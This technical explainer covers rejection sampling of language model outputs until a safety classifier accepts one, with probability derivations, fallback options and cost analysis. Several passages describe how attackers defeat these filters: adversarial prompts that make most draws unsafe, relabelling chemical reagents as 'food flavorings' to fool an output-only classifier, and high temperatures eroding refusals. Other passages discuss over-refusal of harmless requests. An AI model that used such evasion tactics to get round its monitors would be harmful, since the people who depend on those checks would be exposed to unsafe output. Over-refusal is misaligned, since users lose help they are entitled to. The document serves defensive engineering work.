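# Rejection sampling language model outputs until a safety check passes

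## What it means to resample until a safety check passes

Resampling until a safety check passes means showing users only the language model answers that a safety classifier, a model that sorts harmful text from harmless text, has accepted. The system generates an answer to a prompt and delivers it if the classifier accepts it. Otherwise the system discards the answer and generates another for the same prompt, until one passes or it runs out of attempts, in which case it usually refuses. This is commonly called rejection sampling, after a statistical method that draws from a convenient distribution and discards some of the draws so that the rest follow a different one. *Towards Safer Generative Language Models*, a survey by Deng, Cheng and colleagues (2023), calls it the most common strategy once a detector has found a response unsafe.

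The procedure does not change the language model, so an operator can use it with any model and swap in a better classifier at any time. How well it works depends on how often the model produces a safe answer to the given prompt and how often the classifier labels an answer incorrectly.

### Why one prompt gives many answers

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the system picks the next token at random according to those probabilities. It adds the token to the text and repeats the process until the model produces an end marker. The finished text is called a completion.

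Operators control the amount of randomness with a setting called temperature, T. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, the paper that introduced Google's Meena chatbot, give the rule for the probability of token i with logit z_i:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At a temperature of 1, the system samples from the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability towards likely tokens, and higher temperatures shift it towards unlikely ones. At temperature 0, systems use greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token.

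Each pick changes the text on which the next pick depends, so a small early difference can lead to a quite different completion. When the Meena researchers asked their model why it liked the ocean, ten sampled replies ranged from "It's pretty and soothing" to a long one about snorkelling and a marine biology degree in Hawaii. Beam search, a method that searches for the most probable sequences, gave ten variants of the same two sentences. Resampling relies on the variety that sampling produces, since a second attempt would be pointless if every attempt came out the same.

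The variation affects safety as well as wording. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, trying each prompt under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed (the number that starts the random-number generator). Another model labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the prompts received more than one label. When the temperature was held at 1.0 and only the seed changed, 12 to 24% did. At temperature 0, 5 to 12% still did, which Larsen attributes to floating-point arithmetic on graphics chips and to noise in the labelling.

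Most prompts got the same label every time, and the labels varied mainly for certain kinds of request. Larsen counted a prompt as unstable when fewer than 16 of its 20 replies agreed. By that measure, 89% of the requests for copyrighted text were unstable, while none of the 15 about self-harm were. One test of a prompt is therefore weak evidence about the next attempt, and a prompt is better described by a probability. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) give each query an "elicitation probability", the chance that it produces a particular behaviour. They use the largest observed values to forecast failures that would appear only after far more queries than a developer can test.

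### Score, threshold, verdict

A safety classifier scores a piece of text, and the text passes or fails depending on how its score compares with a threshold the operator chooses. In *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety* (2023), for instance, a classifier with 2.7 billion parameters assigns each response a probability of being safe, and a threshold of 0.5 determines whether the response is flagged.

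There is no special reason to set the threshold at 0.5. A stricter threshold catches more harmful text but also rejects more harmless text. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's filters against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In early experiments, they chose the threshold by its effect on ordinary users, setting it so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. Their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic.

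The result of the check also depends on what text the classifier receives. Deng and colleagues point out that "I agree with you" is harmless on its own but may be objectionable as a reply to an abusive remark. A classifier that receives only the completion cannot distinguish these cases, so some systems, including Anthropic's newer one, also give it the prompt.

Every classifier flags some safe text and misses some unsafe text. *Viola* (2021), a paper on a chatbot of that name, reports that a ready-made classifier marked "i kicked his butt in Mario Kart" as offensive. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) warn in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* that the conversation suffers if the classifier flags too many safe utterances, and that toxic language gets through if it misses unsafe ones.

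### Three forms of the procedure

In the simplest form, the system samples completions until one passes the check, then delivers it without looking for a better one. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) uses this method to keep a general-purpose model within a chosen subject. Instead of using a safety classifier, its algorithm accepts a text unless the general model gives it a much higher probability than does a second model trained only on material about that subject. The resampling loop is the same as with a safety check, with a fixed cap on the number of attempts.

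Best-of-N draws a fixed number of completions, N, removes those that the classifier rejects, and returns the best of the rest. A second score, often from a reward model, determines which is best by rating completions for quality or helpfulness. The removal step is a safety veto because it applies however high a completion's reward is. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) distinguish ranking, which picks the best of several candidates, from verification, which accepts or rejects each candidate on its own against a criterion. Ranking alone always returns a completion, even when all N are bad, whereas a veto can leave the system with nothing to return.

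The system therefore needs a fallback, usually a fixed refusal, for when no draw passes. If the operator allows only one draw, the loop is an ordinary output filter that either delivers the text or blocks it. *Safe responses matter* (2026) describes such a filter for models that handle images as well as text. Several small classifiers take the model's internal states as input, and their majority vote determines whether the system shows or withholds the response.

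### Notation and two example prompts

A handful of quantities describe all these variants. The base model is the language model before any filtering, and a draw is one complete, independently sampled completion for a given prompt. The rest are chances or limits:

- s, the safe-completion probability, is the chance that one draw for the prompt is truly safe. A refusal by the base model counts as safe.
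- b, the false pass rate, is the chance that the classifier accepts an unsafe completion.
- r, the false rejection rate, is the chance that the classifier rejects a safe completion.
- a, the acceptance probability, is the chance that one draw passes the check.
- K, the draw limit, is the largest number of draws the system allows before it uses the fallback.

"Truly safe" means meeting the standard the operator intends to enforce, regardless of the classifier's verdict. If the target behaviour of Jones and colleagues is any unsafe completion, their elicitation probability equals 1 − s. All the rates are for a particular prompt. A classifier that always gives the same verdict on the same text can still have a false pass rate of 1% on a prompt, because b is an average over the many unsafe completions that the base model might write.

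A draw can pass in two ways. It is safe and the classifier accepts it, or it is unsafe and the classifier accepts it by mistake. Adding the two chances gives

a = s(1 − r) + (1 − s)b

Two prompts serve as running examples. The ordinary prompt is an everyday request that the base model nearly always responds to safely. The attacked prompt comes from someone who has found wording that defeats the base model's safety training.

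| | Ordinary prompt | Attacked prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-completion probability, s | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| False rejection rate, r | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| False pass rate, b | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Chance that a draw is safe and passes, s(1 − r) | 0.9310 | 0.0095 |
| Chance that a draw is unsafe and passes, (1 − s)b | 0.0002 | 0.0099 |
| Acceptance probability, a | 0.9312 | 0.0194 |

These values are hypothetical. The attacked prompt is an extreme case, since Larsen's four models refused between 78.5 and 92.5% of harmful requests that had no attack wording. A false rejection rate of 5% is high compared with the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's system flagged, though that system covers only one narrow family of harms.

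Holding b at 0.01 for both prompts is a simplification that probably makes resampling look safer than it is. An attacker can try to fool the classifier as well as the base model. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who got a model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which hid the meaning from a classifier that saw only the output. Stroebl and colleagues found a similar effect without an attacker, in programming tasks checked by unit tests. Problems that need more attempts tend to be harder, and wrong solutions to them are more likely to pass. On a real attacked prompt, b may well be higher than on an ordinary one, but keeping it fixed isolates the effect of a fall in s.

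Different papers use "false positive" for opposite errors, so a low false-positive rate can mean either that a check rarely rejects harmless outputs or that it rarely passes bad ones. Cunningham and colleagues treat harmful text as the positive class, so a false positive is a harmless exchange that the classifier flags, and its rate corresponds to r. The earlier Anthropic paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), follows the same convention when it caps the false-positive rate on ordinary chats. For Stroebl and colleagues, a positive is an output that passes, so a false positive is a wrong answer that the check lets through, and its rate corresponds to b. *Safe responses matter* labels harmful samples "negative" and everything else "positive", so a false positive is a harmful sample mistaken for a safe one.

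### Origins in dialogue systems

The procedure developed in chatbot research, where models trained on internet conversations tended to repeat their content. *A Talker Ensemble* (2018) describes an early case, the University of Wrocław's entry to a 2017 chatbot contest. The developers relied on comments from internet forums and soon found that a list of forbidden words could not keep out the bad comments. So they trained a small network to rate toxicity and kept only the pairs of utterances that it rated below 0.4.

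Meena, a 2020 chatbot, sampled 20 candidate replies independently and returned the one its model gave the highest probability. In the full version, a classifier also removed potentially sensitive or toxic candidates during conversations. Choosing from 20 candidates instead of taking a single one raised the share of sensible and specific replies by about ten percentage points, but choosing from 400 made the replies less sensible than choosing from 20.

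In the same year, Xu and colleagues used a classifier to check both the user's messages and the bot's. If either failed the check, the bot gave a stock reply or changed the subject to one of 1,087 safe topics. To make the classifier harder to fool, the researchers paid crowdworkers to provoke chatbots into unsafe replies and trained it on the resulting dialogues. In 2021, chatbots such as *Viola* and *CASPR* removed offensive or sensitive candidate replies and then ranked the rest.

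Google's LaMDA is the clearest forerunner of the best-of-N form. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (*LaMDA*, 2022) trained one model both to write responses and to score them. The safety training used 8,000 dialogues in which crowdworkers had rated the model's responses against a list of safety objectives. In use, the model generated candidate responses, and the system dropped any whose predicted safety fell below a threshold. It ranked the rest by a weighted sum in which sensibleness counted three times as much as specificity or interestingness, and sent the top one to the user. Scoring took little extra compute, since the model had already processed the response and needed only a few more tokens to rate it.

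Reranking, or rejection sampling, was routine by 2022, when *DIRECTOR* (Arora, Shuster and colleagues) called it perhaps the most common way to control a model while it generates text. On toxic prompts from Wikipedia comments, an independent classifier judged 61% of a baseline chatbot's replies safe, and reranking the chatbot's candidate replies raised the figure to 75%. Arora, Shuster and colleagues note that reranking can help only if some of the candidates are good, a limit that the remaining 25% illustrates. Around the same time, a DeepMind study of detoxification and Redwood Research's work on a classifier for descriptions of injury examined the filters more closely.

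### A different use of the same name

"Rejection sampling" also refers to a way of building training data. A developer generates or collects many texts, keeps those that pass a check, and trains a model on them. LaMDA's developers filtered 2.5 million turns of dialogue down to 800,000, using the same safety and quality scores that they applied to live responses, and fine-tuned the model on the remaining turns. Stroebl and colleagues note that developers of reasoning models select training examples this way, with a verifier as the check.

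The classifier's mistakes have different effects in the two uses. In training, an unsafe text that passes becomes one example among many and may influence everything the model later writes. No user sees the text the filter examined, and the filter need not run again after training. In deployment, the check runs on every request and does not change the model, so an unsafe completion that passes goes to the user who made the request. The rates s, b and r defined here describe the deployed system.

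## Building the loop and deciding what happens when nothing passes

The simplest version is five lines long. Its inputs are a prompt, the base model, a classifier whose threshold the operator has already set, a draw limit K, and a fallback.

1. Set a counter i to 1.
2. Draw a complete completion from the base model, starting from the original prompt.
3. Run the classifier on the completion. If it accepts, deliver the completion and stop.
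4. If it rejects, discard the completion and add 1 to i. If i is no greater than K, return to line 2.
5. If i has passed K, deliver the fallback.

In *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) study the loop without a draw limit. They assume that the model can produce at least one acceptable text, since otherwise the loop would never end. That assumption is too weak for a live service, because a model that produces an acceptable text only once in a billion draws satisfies it but would take too long to reply.

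### Which completions come out

Let p(y) be the chance that one draw from the base model is the completion y. Suppose that the draws are independent and that the classifier always gives the same verdict on the same text. For the loop to deliver an accepted completion y on attempt i, the first i − 1 draws must all fail, and draw i must be y. The chance of this is

P(deliver y on attempt i) = (1 − a)^(i−1) p(y)

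Without a draw limit, the total chance of delivering y is the sum over every i. The series 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + … adds up to 1/a, so

q(y) = p(y) / a if the classifier accepts y, and q(y) = 0 if it rejects y

The loop's outputs follow the base model's distribution conditioned on acceptance. The loop removes the rejected texts and scales up the probability of every other text by the same factor. If the base model is twice as likely to write one accepted answer as another, the loop is also twice as likely to return it. According to *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025), conditioning is the only method that preserves the relative probabilities of everything that meets the condition. The condition here is acceptance, so unsafe completions that the classifier wrongly accepts also keep their relative probabilities.

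With a draw limit, the sum stops after K terms and equals p(y)[1 − (1 − a)^K] / a. The chance that at least one of K draws passes is 1 − (1 − a)^K. Dividing the sum by this chance gives p(y) / a again, so the limit changes how often the loop returns a completion, but not the distribution of those completions. The remaining probability, (1 − a)^K, goes to the fallback. With K = 10, the attacked prompt ends in the fallback 82% of the time, and the ordinary prompt about twice in a trillion requests.

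### Why no other filter stays closer to the base model

A filter should change the model's behaviour as little as possible beyond removing what it rejects. The usual measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate:

D(q‖p) = Σ q(y) ln [q(y) / p(y)]

For every text the loop can deliver, the ratio q(y) / p(y) equals 1/a. The average of its logarithm is therefore ln(1/a), so

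D(q‖p) = −ln a

The divergence is 0.07 for the ordinary prompt, where most draws pass, and 3.94 for the attacked one, where most fail. The more often draws fail, the more the loop changes the model's output distribution.

Now let h be any other distribution that gives rejected texts no probability. On accepted texts p(y) = a q(y), and substituting this into the definition gives

D(h‖p) = Σ h(y) ln [h(y) / (a q(y))] = D(h‖q) − ln a

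A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So D(h‖p) is at least −ln a, and equals it only when h is q. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) derives the same result for a single token, with the total probability of the permitted tokens in place of a.

A system that always returned the same approved sentence y would also avoid every rejected text. But its divergence from the model's output distribution would be −ln p(y), where p(y) is the model's probability of writing that sentence. This divergence is very large because the model rarely writes any particular sentence.

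Blocking forbidden words as the model writes can produce a different mix of replies from discarding whole replies that contain them. Suppose a model begins a reply with X or Y, each half the time, and then adds one more word. After X, that word is "bad" 90% of the time, while after Y it never is. If the system discards whole replies that contain "bad", only 9% of the surviving replies begin with X (0.05 out of 0.55). If it instead forbids "bad" at the second step and rescales the remaining probabilities, half of the replies still begin with X. Word-by-word blocking therefore over-represents replies whose openings the model would seldom have finished acceptably. Taking more samples does not correct this. In an example with Llama 3.1 8B, *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) found that the divergence between word-by-word filtering and the conditional distribution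 did not shrink as the model produced more samples.

Training cannot exactly replace the loop either. Kim and colleagues point out that standard fine-tuning never reduces a token's probability to exactly zero, so a forbidden text always remains possible. They also prove that for some models and checks, no efficient token-by-token model reproduces q, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, which most computer scientists doubt.

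Both KL results assume that the classifier always gives the same output for the same text. If its output varies from run to run, the loop returns y with probability p(y)c(y) / a, where c(y) is the chance that the classifier accepts y. The loop then favours texts that the classifier accepts more reliably.

### Keeping the draws independent

The proof fails if one attempt influences the next, so each draw should use only the original prompt, with fresh randomness. Showing the model its rejected answer and asking for a better one may work well, but the second answer then comes from a different distribution, and (1 − a)^K no longer gives the chance of reaching the fallback.

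Greedy decoding, a fixed random seed, or a cache that returns stored replies for repeated prompts makes the attempts dependent, because later ones mostly repeat the first.

*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) describes methods that use past failures to avoid drawing the same invalid text twice, without distorting the result. This helps most when a check can reject an opening, which rules out every text that begins with it. It helps less when a classifier judges only whole completions, because each rejection rules out a single text, and a long answer is unlikely to recur word for word.

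Serving software can store the model's calculations for the prompt, known as the KV cache, and reuse them for every draw. The draws are still independent, and only the completion has to be generated again.

### What the classifier reads

Giving the classifier the prompt as well as the completion supplies useful context but creates a risk specific to resampling. If the harmful request itself triggers the classifier, it may reject the base model's refusals too. The false rejection rate r then approaches 1 on that prompt, and the loop keeps discarding refusals that should pass.

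In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) use a language model as a safety judge to label responses. They give the judge the whole conversation but instruct it to assess only the assistant's response, noting that the user's message may be hateful or harmful. The researchers agreed with its labels on 256 of 280 examples (91.4%) in a balanced sample.

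### Withholding the text until the check is complete

Most chatbots stream their answers, showing each word as the model produces it. A loop that judges whole completions cannot do this, because the user would already have read part of any completion the classifier rejects. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) treats streaming as a series of irreversible release decisions, and counts a guard as having failed if it detects a violation only after releasing it.

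The cost is mainly in waiting time. *SentGuard* (2026), which presents a classifier that checks one sentence at a time, gives formulas for the delay. If a response has N tokens, the model writes v tokens per second, and a check takes D seconds, then checking the finished response takes

T = N/v + D

In the paper's main analysis, the average response has 160 tokens in 16 sentences, and one check takes 36 milliseconds. At an assumed speed of 50 tokens per second, the user waits 3.24 seconds before seeing anything, and generating the text takes almost all of that time. A second attempt doubles the wait to 6.47 seconds. If the system instead released each sentence after checking it, the first sentence could appear after about a quarter of a second.

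Running the classifier while the base model generates text can reduce the time spent on checking, but not the time spent on generation. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) estimates that such a classifier adds delay only when each of its decisions takes longer than the model takes to generate a token.

Releasing text before the whole response has been checked risks showing the user harmful content. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes ResponseGuard, a classifier for text and images, and tests it on harmful answers one sentence at a time. It interrupted 95.0% of them before they finished and withheld 87.7% of the harmful text. The rest would have reached the user, and resampling cannot retract it. Resampling whole responses therefore suits short replies, emails and background tasks better than long live answers.

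### One at a time or all at once

The system can draw completions one at a time or generate K of them in parallel. Sequential drawing stops as soon as a completion passes, so it wastes little computation, but each failed draw adds to the delay. Parallel drawing takes roughly as long as one draw if the hardware has spare capacity, but the operator pays for every completion the system starts.

A system that draws completions in parallel should number them in advance and deliver the lowest-numbered one that passes, which gives the same output distribution as drawing them one at a time. Delivering whichever passing completion finishes first favours short answers, and refusals tend to be short. In one test that capped replies at 128 tokens, refusals had a median length of about 30 tokens, while the median sampled answer reached the cap. A refusal would therefore usually finish first and be delivered,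 even when the user had asked a harmless question.

Einbinder and colleagues combine the two approaches in a loop that chooses one token at a time. They draw one candidate first, then draw the other 39 together only if the check rejects it. If the same method were used for whole completions, 93% of requests like the ordinary prompt would need only one draw, and harder prompts would take about two rounds.

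### Temperature helps the loop and can weaken refusals

The extra variety at a higher temperature helps when the model's usual answer fails the check, but it can also lead the model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on seven open models with 2,650 harmful and harmless prompts. They recorded which prompts each model refused under greedy decoding, then sampled ten replies to each prompt at temperatures of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. They used a vote among three classifiers to decide whether each reply was a refusal.

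At a temperature of 1.0, 94.0% to 99.7% of the sampled replies to these refused prompts were still refusals, depending on the model and prompt set. At 2.0, the range was 84.0% to 97.9%. Some of the drop came from incoherent text, which the researchers did not count as a refusal.

The figures are worse when a system draws repeatedly. At a temperature of 2.0, 14.5 to 38.2% of the refused prompts received at least one coherent answer in ten samples. At 1.0, 3.2 to 17.2% did. Not all of those answers were harmful, since the models had also refused some harmless prompts. The risk for a sequential loop is lower than these rates, because the loop normally stops once it draws a refusal that the classifier accepts. Best-of-N sampling carries more risk because it continues after a refusal and may then rank an answer above it.

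Howard and colleagues' remedy, refusal-gated decoding, tests for a refusal before any random sampling:

1. The model begins a greedy answer, and the system compares it after each token with a list of known refusal openings.
2. If one of the first three tokens departs from every opening on the list, the system throws away this trial answer and samples normally from the original prompt.
3. If the text still matches, greedy decoding continues. The system returns the result as a refusal if it matches to the end, and otherwise discards it and samples.

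The list combines common phrases with openings learned from each model's own refusals. A short trial is enough to find these openings because refusals are uniform. Qwen2.5-7B refused 91 harmful prompts in one set under greedy decoding, and 87 of those refusals began with "I'm sorry, but I".

At a temperature of 2.0, the gate raised the average share of refusals preserved from 91.9% to 98.3%. The share of refused prompts with at least one coherent answer in ten fell to between 1.5% and 11.9%. For prompts the model did not refuse, the gate added 2.2% to 4.3% to the median response time, whereas writing out a full greedy answer first nearly doubled it. A variant that predicts refusal from the model's activations after it reads the prompt added at most 0.5%.

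The gate keeps unnecessary refusals as well as justified ones. On prompts that should be answered, it lowered the share answered by 0.2 to 8.1 percentage points compared with ordinary sampling. It also adds no protection when the greedy answer is harmful. That is probably the case for the attacked prompt, where 99% of draws are unsafe.

Howard and colleagues tested the gate without an output check or retries. A builder could place it before line 2 of the loop, so that the system delivers a greedy refusal at once and resamples only for the remaining prompts. The proof above would still apply to those prompts, because the system discards the trial answer and the later draws do not depend on it. A simpler precaution is to keep the temperature near 1.0. In Larsen's experiment, changing the seed at that temperature changed the safety label on many harmful prompts, so the loop may not need a higher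 setting.

### What to deliver when every draw fails

The fallback matters most on the prompts where the base model is least safe. The table shows the risk each fallback adds on the attacked prompt with K = 10, where 82.2% of requests reach the fallback. It leaves out unsafe completions that pass the check during the loop, since their rate is the same in every row. The cautious model is hypothetical, with a safe-completion probability of 0.9 on this prompt and the same classifier error rates as before.

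| Fallback | Chance that a request ends with an unsafe completion from the fallback |
|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 0 |
| Rejected draw with the best safety score | At least 0.818 |
| One draw from a cautious model, unchecked | 0.082 |
| One draw from a cautious model, checked, with a fixed refusal if it fails | 0.0008 |
| Human reviewer | Depends on the reviewer |

A fixed refusal takes no compute to generate and contains only text the operator has approved. But it is a poor response to legitimate requests that the classifier misjudges, such as a nurse's question about overdoses. If the false rejection rate on such a question is close to 1, every draw fails and the user receives a refusal with no explanation.

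Published accounts of output filters mostly describe stopping the answer without retrying. Howard and colleagues write that Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers score the partial response at each token and can halt generation. According to *SafeSpec* (2026), safety mechanisms typically end generation and substitute a fixed refusal when the score falls below a threshold. Stopping suits a streaming service because part of the answer may already be on the user's screen.

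*SafeSpec* argues that this approach gives the model no way to recover. In its alternative, when the safety score drops, a small draft model proposes several versions of the next step in the answer. A larger model scores them, and the system continues with the highest-scoring version. This can fix an answer that has gone wrong at one point. But even the highest score may be below the threshold, so keeping the safety veto means also requiring the chosen version to pass.

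### Why the least-bad candidate is a poor fallback

Returning the best-scoring rejected draw seems like a sensible compromise, and it is common in related work. *LATTS* (2025), a method for step-by-step problem solving with a verifier, offers four options when no candidate step is accepted: give a default answer such as "I don't know", take the best-scoring reject, go back one step, or start again. Taking the best reject is reasonable in mathematics, because a doubtful step may still lead to the right answer and a wrong answer may be little worse than no answer.

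When the loop filters for safety, it reaches the fallback only after the classifier has rejected all K candidates. If the fallback returns the least bad candidate, it delivers an output that the classifier rejected. The threshold then no longer blocks anything, and an attacker who can make all K candidates unsafe is certain to receive an unsafe output.

The example prompts show how badly this works. The unsafe share of rejected draws is

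(1 − s)(1 − b) / (1 − a)

For the attacked prompt, 99.95% of rejected draws are unsafe, so even a perfect ranking of the ten rejected draws could find a safe one only about 0.5% of the time. For the ordinary prompt, 71% of rejected draws are safe, so returning one would often do no harm, but that prompt almost never reaches the fallback when K is 10. The attacked prompt reaches it far more often, and the fallback then almost always returns an unsafe output.

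Einbinder and colleagues' results seem at first to contradict this. Their method samples up to K candidates for each token and accepts the first one that a classifier estimates is likely enough to lead to a safe response. If none qualifies, it falls back to the candidate with the highest estimate. On one set of prompts, with the strictest threshold, the fallback rate was around 70%, yet the judge labelled about 95% of the responses harmless, compared with 84% for the unfiltered model.

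The model can still change direction after a poor token, but not after a poor completion. The prompts were also much easier than the attacked prompt, since the base model answered most of them safely on its own. Raising K from 10 to 80 left the fallback rate at about 70%, which suggests that in most fallback cases there were almost no acceptable tokens to find.

### Passing the request to another model or a person

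A more cautious model starts from a higher s and can give the user something better than a refusal. It might be a separate model with stronger safety training, or the same model with stricter instructions. The system should check this model's output too. In the table, the check cuts the added risk by a factor of 100, because an unsafe answer reaches the user only if the cautious model writes it and the classifier misses it. In practice the gain could be smaller, since wording that defeats one model may also defeat the other, and the cautious model's unsafe answers may be harder to detect.

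A more cautious model can also refuse more harmless requests, as Howard and colleagues found when they tested SafeDecoding, an existing method that uses a safety-trained version of a model to steer the first two tokens of each answer. On Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 2.0, SafeDecoding refused 93.4% of the harmful prompts in the largest test set, compared with 75.7% for the refusal gate. But it answered only 70.9% of that set's harmless prompts, compared with 91.9% for the gate, and just 33.9% of a smaller set of harmless prompts. Those refusals would be a serious problem if the cautious model handled every request, but as a fallback it would handle only requests on which all K draws had failed.

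Setting the temperature to 0 is a precaution that takes less compute and needs no second model. On the same kind of harmful prompts, Qwen3.8-27B refused 88.3% at temperature 0 (greedy decoding) and 78.7% at temperature 2.0. Greedy decoding can restore a refusal that random sampling would have missed, but it will not help if the attack has changed the model's most likely answer.

A human reviewer can recognise a legitimate request that the classifier keeps rejecting and write a reply themselves. Review is too slow for most conversations, but it can work for a drafted email or a non-urgent report. When ResponseGuard deferred the half of its cases it was least confident about, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%, but half of all traffic is far more than most teams could read. Referring only requests that fail K times shortens the queue, but a high proportion of those requests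 will be attacks. While a request awaits review, the system should send a fixed refusal or a notice of delay, and hold back every rejected draft until the reviewer approves it.

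## How many draws the loop needs, and why adversarial prompts raise the number

The loop returns its first draw on most ordinary requests, but on the attacked prompt it would need more than fifty draws on average if it had no limit. Both results follow from the acceptance probability a, which depends mainly on how often the base model answers the prompt safely.

### The expected number of draws

The loop makes draw i only if the i − 1 draws before it all failed, and the chance of that is (1 − a)^(i−1). Each draw that takes place adds one to the count, so the expected number of draws is the sum of these chances. Without a draw limit,

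E[draws] = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + … = 1/a

With a limit of K, the sum stops after K terms:

E[draws] = [1 − (1 − a)^K] / a

The ordinary prompt has a = 0.9312 and needs 1.07 draws on average, with or without a limit of ten. The attacked prompt has a = 0.0194 and needs an average of 51.5 draws without a limit, but the loop makes only 9.2 on average with K = 10. The limit lowers the average because the loop stops after ten failed draws, and 82% of these requests end in the fallback.

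The expected number of draws also grows with how far the filter moves the model's output distribution. The KL divergence of the filtered distribution from the original is −ln a, where a is the probability that a draw passes the check. If the loop has no limit on draws, the expected number is e raised to that divergence, and each additional unit of divergence multiplies it by about 2.7.

Individual requests can need far more or far fewer draws than the average of 51.5. The chance that the loop needs more than n draws is (1 − a)^n. On the ordinary prompt, 6.9% of requests need a second draw and 0.5% need a third. On the attacked prompt, with no limit on draws, half of all requests would need at least 36 draws, 5% at least 153, and 1% at least 236, which is more than four times the average.

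### Compute and waiting time

Every draw costs one generation and one check. Let c₀ be the cost of processing the prompt once, g the average cost of generating a completion for it, and c the cost of running the classifier. Then

E[cost] = c₀ + E[draws] × (g + c)

Here g is an average over all completions the base model writes for the prompt, including those the loop discards. By Wald's identity, the formula holds even if long completions fail the check more often than short ones. Refusals tend to be short, so an attack that replaces them with full answers raises both g and the number of draws.

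The classifier's share of the compute varies widely between systems. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that Anthropic's earlier pair of classifiers, one for the prompt and one for the output, had an overhead of 23.7% of inference compute. If every draw includes that full overhead, an ordinary request takes 1.33 times as much compute as a single unchecked generation. An attacked request takes 11.3 times as much with K = 10, and 64 times as much without a limit. These totals are slightly too high, because the system needs to check the prompt only once.

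Cunningham and colleagues later greatly reduced the compute the check needs. Their final system uses less than a fortieth as much as a single classifier that reads prompt and output together, which itself used about 50% more than the earlier pair. If the 23.7% figure still applies, the new overhead is around 1%. The reduction comes partly from a linear probe, a very small classifier that takes as its input the activations the base model has already computed. Almost all the compute used for retrying then goes to generating more completions.

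When the loop draws completions one at a time, waiting time grows in proportion to the number of draws. A 160-token draw and its check take 3.24 seconds, so the attacked prompt takes about 30 seconds on average with a limit of K = 10 and nearly three minutes without a limit. Drawing in parallel removes most of that wait but raises the number of draws for an ordinary request from 1.07 to ten.

### Why the inverse scaling is unavoidable

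Better selection cannot get round the problem. Suppose that the classifier never makes a mistake and that a perfect reward model ranks the candidates. The system can still deliver a safe completion from the base model only if at least one of its K draws is safe. Each draw is safe with probability s, and the chance that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so

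P(at least one safe completion in K draws) ≤ Ks

For independent draws, the exact probability of getting at least one safe completion in K draws is 1 − (1 − s)^K. On the attacked prompt, this is 9.6% for ten draws, just under the bound of 10%. By the same bound, finding a safe completion with probability t takes at least t/s draws. For a 50% chance on the attacked prompt, the bound gives a minimum of 50 draws, and the exact formula gives 69.

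The bound covers sequential and parallel drawing, best-of-N, and any voting or stopping rule, because none of these can return a safe completion if none was drawn. The bound also holds when the draws are not independent, as long as each has the same chance s of being safe.

When s is 0.01, the attacked prompt produces a safe completion about once in 100 draws, but the loop stops after 51.5 draws on average because the classifier sometimes accepts an unsafe completion. Slightly more than half of the completions it accepts on this prompt are unsafe.

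*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proves a similar limit for algorithms that steer a base model towards higher-reward responses. In the worst case, such an algorithm must either request rewards for a number of responses proportional to the number of possible responses, which is enormous for text, or use a number of samples that grows with a "coverage" coefficient, up to ceilings that depend on the other settings of the problem. Coverage measures how much more probable the desired responses are under the target distribution than under the base model. If the target is the base model's output restricted to safe completions, this ratio is 1/s for every safe text, where s is the probability that a draw from the base model is safe.

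*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) measures computation by the number of queries to the model, in a framework that covers both best-of-N and rejection sampling. It shows that poor coverage also limits how good the chosen response can be when the reward model makes errors. To escape these limits, a system has to stop drawing whole completions from the same distribution. It could instead check text during generation or use a better proposal distribution.

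### A few hard prompts can dominate the average

Without a draw limit, the average number of draws per request across an operator's traffic is the mean of 1/a over all prompts, where a is the probability that a draw for a given prompt passes the check. This average is at least 1 divided by the mean of a, and it can be much larger.

Suppose that 99% of requests resemble the ordinary prompt and 1% resemble the attacked one. The average acceptance probability is 0.922, and its reciprocal is about 1.08, but the true average is 1.58 draws per request. The attacked requests account for a third of all draws, and would account for half if they made up just over 2% of requests. Capping the loop at K = 10 draws lowers the average across the original mix to 1.15.

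For some distributions of a, the average has no finite value. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models the chance that an attack succeeds on a given query as a draw from a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. If a follows a beta distribution with parameters α and β, then

E[1/a] = (α + β − 1) / (α − 1) when α > 1, and E[1/a] is infinite when α ≤ 1

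With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the average acceptance probability is 91%, and only one prompt in a thousand has an acceptance probability below 1%. Yet the expected number of draws is infinite. Prompts with acceptance probabilities between 0.001 and 0.01 add about 0.23 draws to the average. Prompts between 0.0001 and 0.001 are ten times rarer but need ten times as many draws, so they also add about 0.23. Each lower range, continuing by factors of ten, adds the same amount.

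Limiting each request to K draws removes the problem. In this example, the average is 1.27 draws with K = 10, 1.73 with K = 1,000, and only 2.42 with K = 1,000,000.

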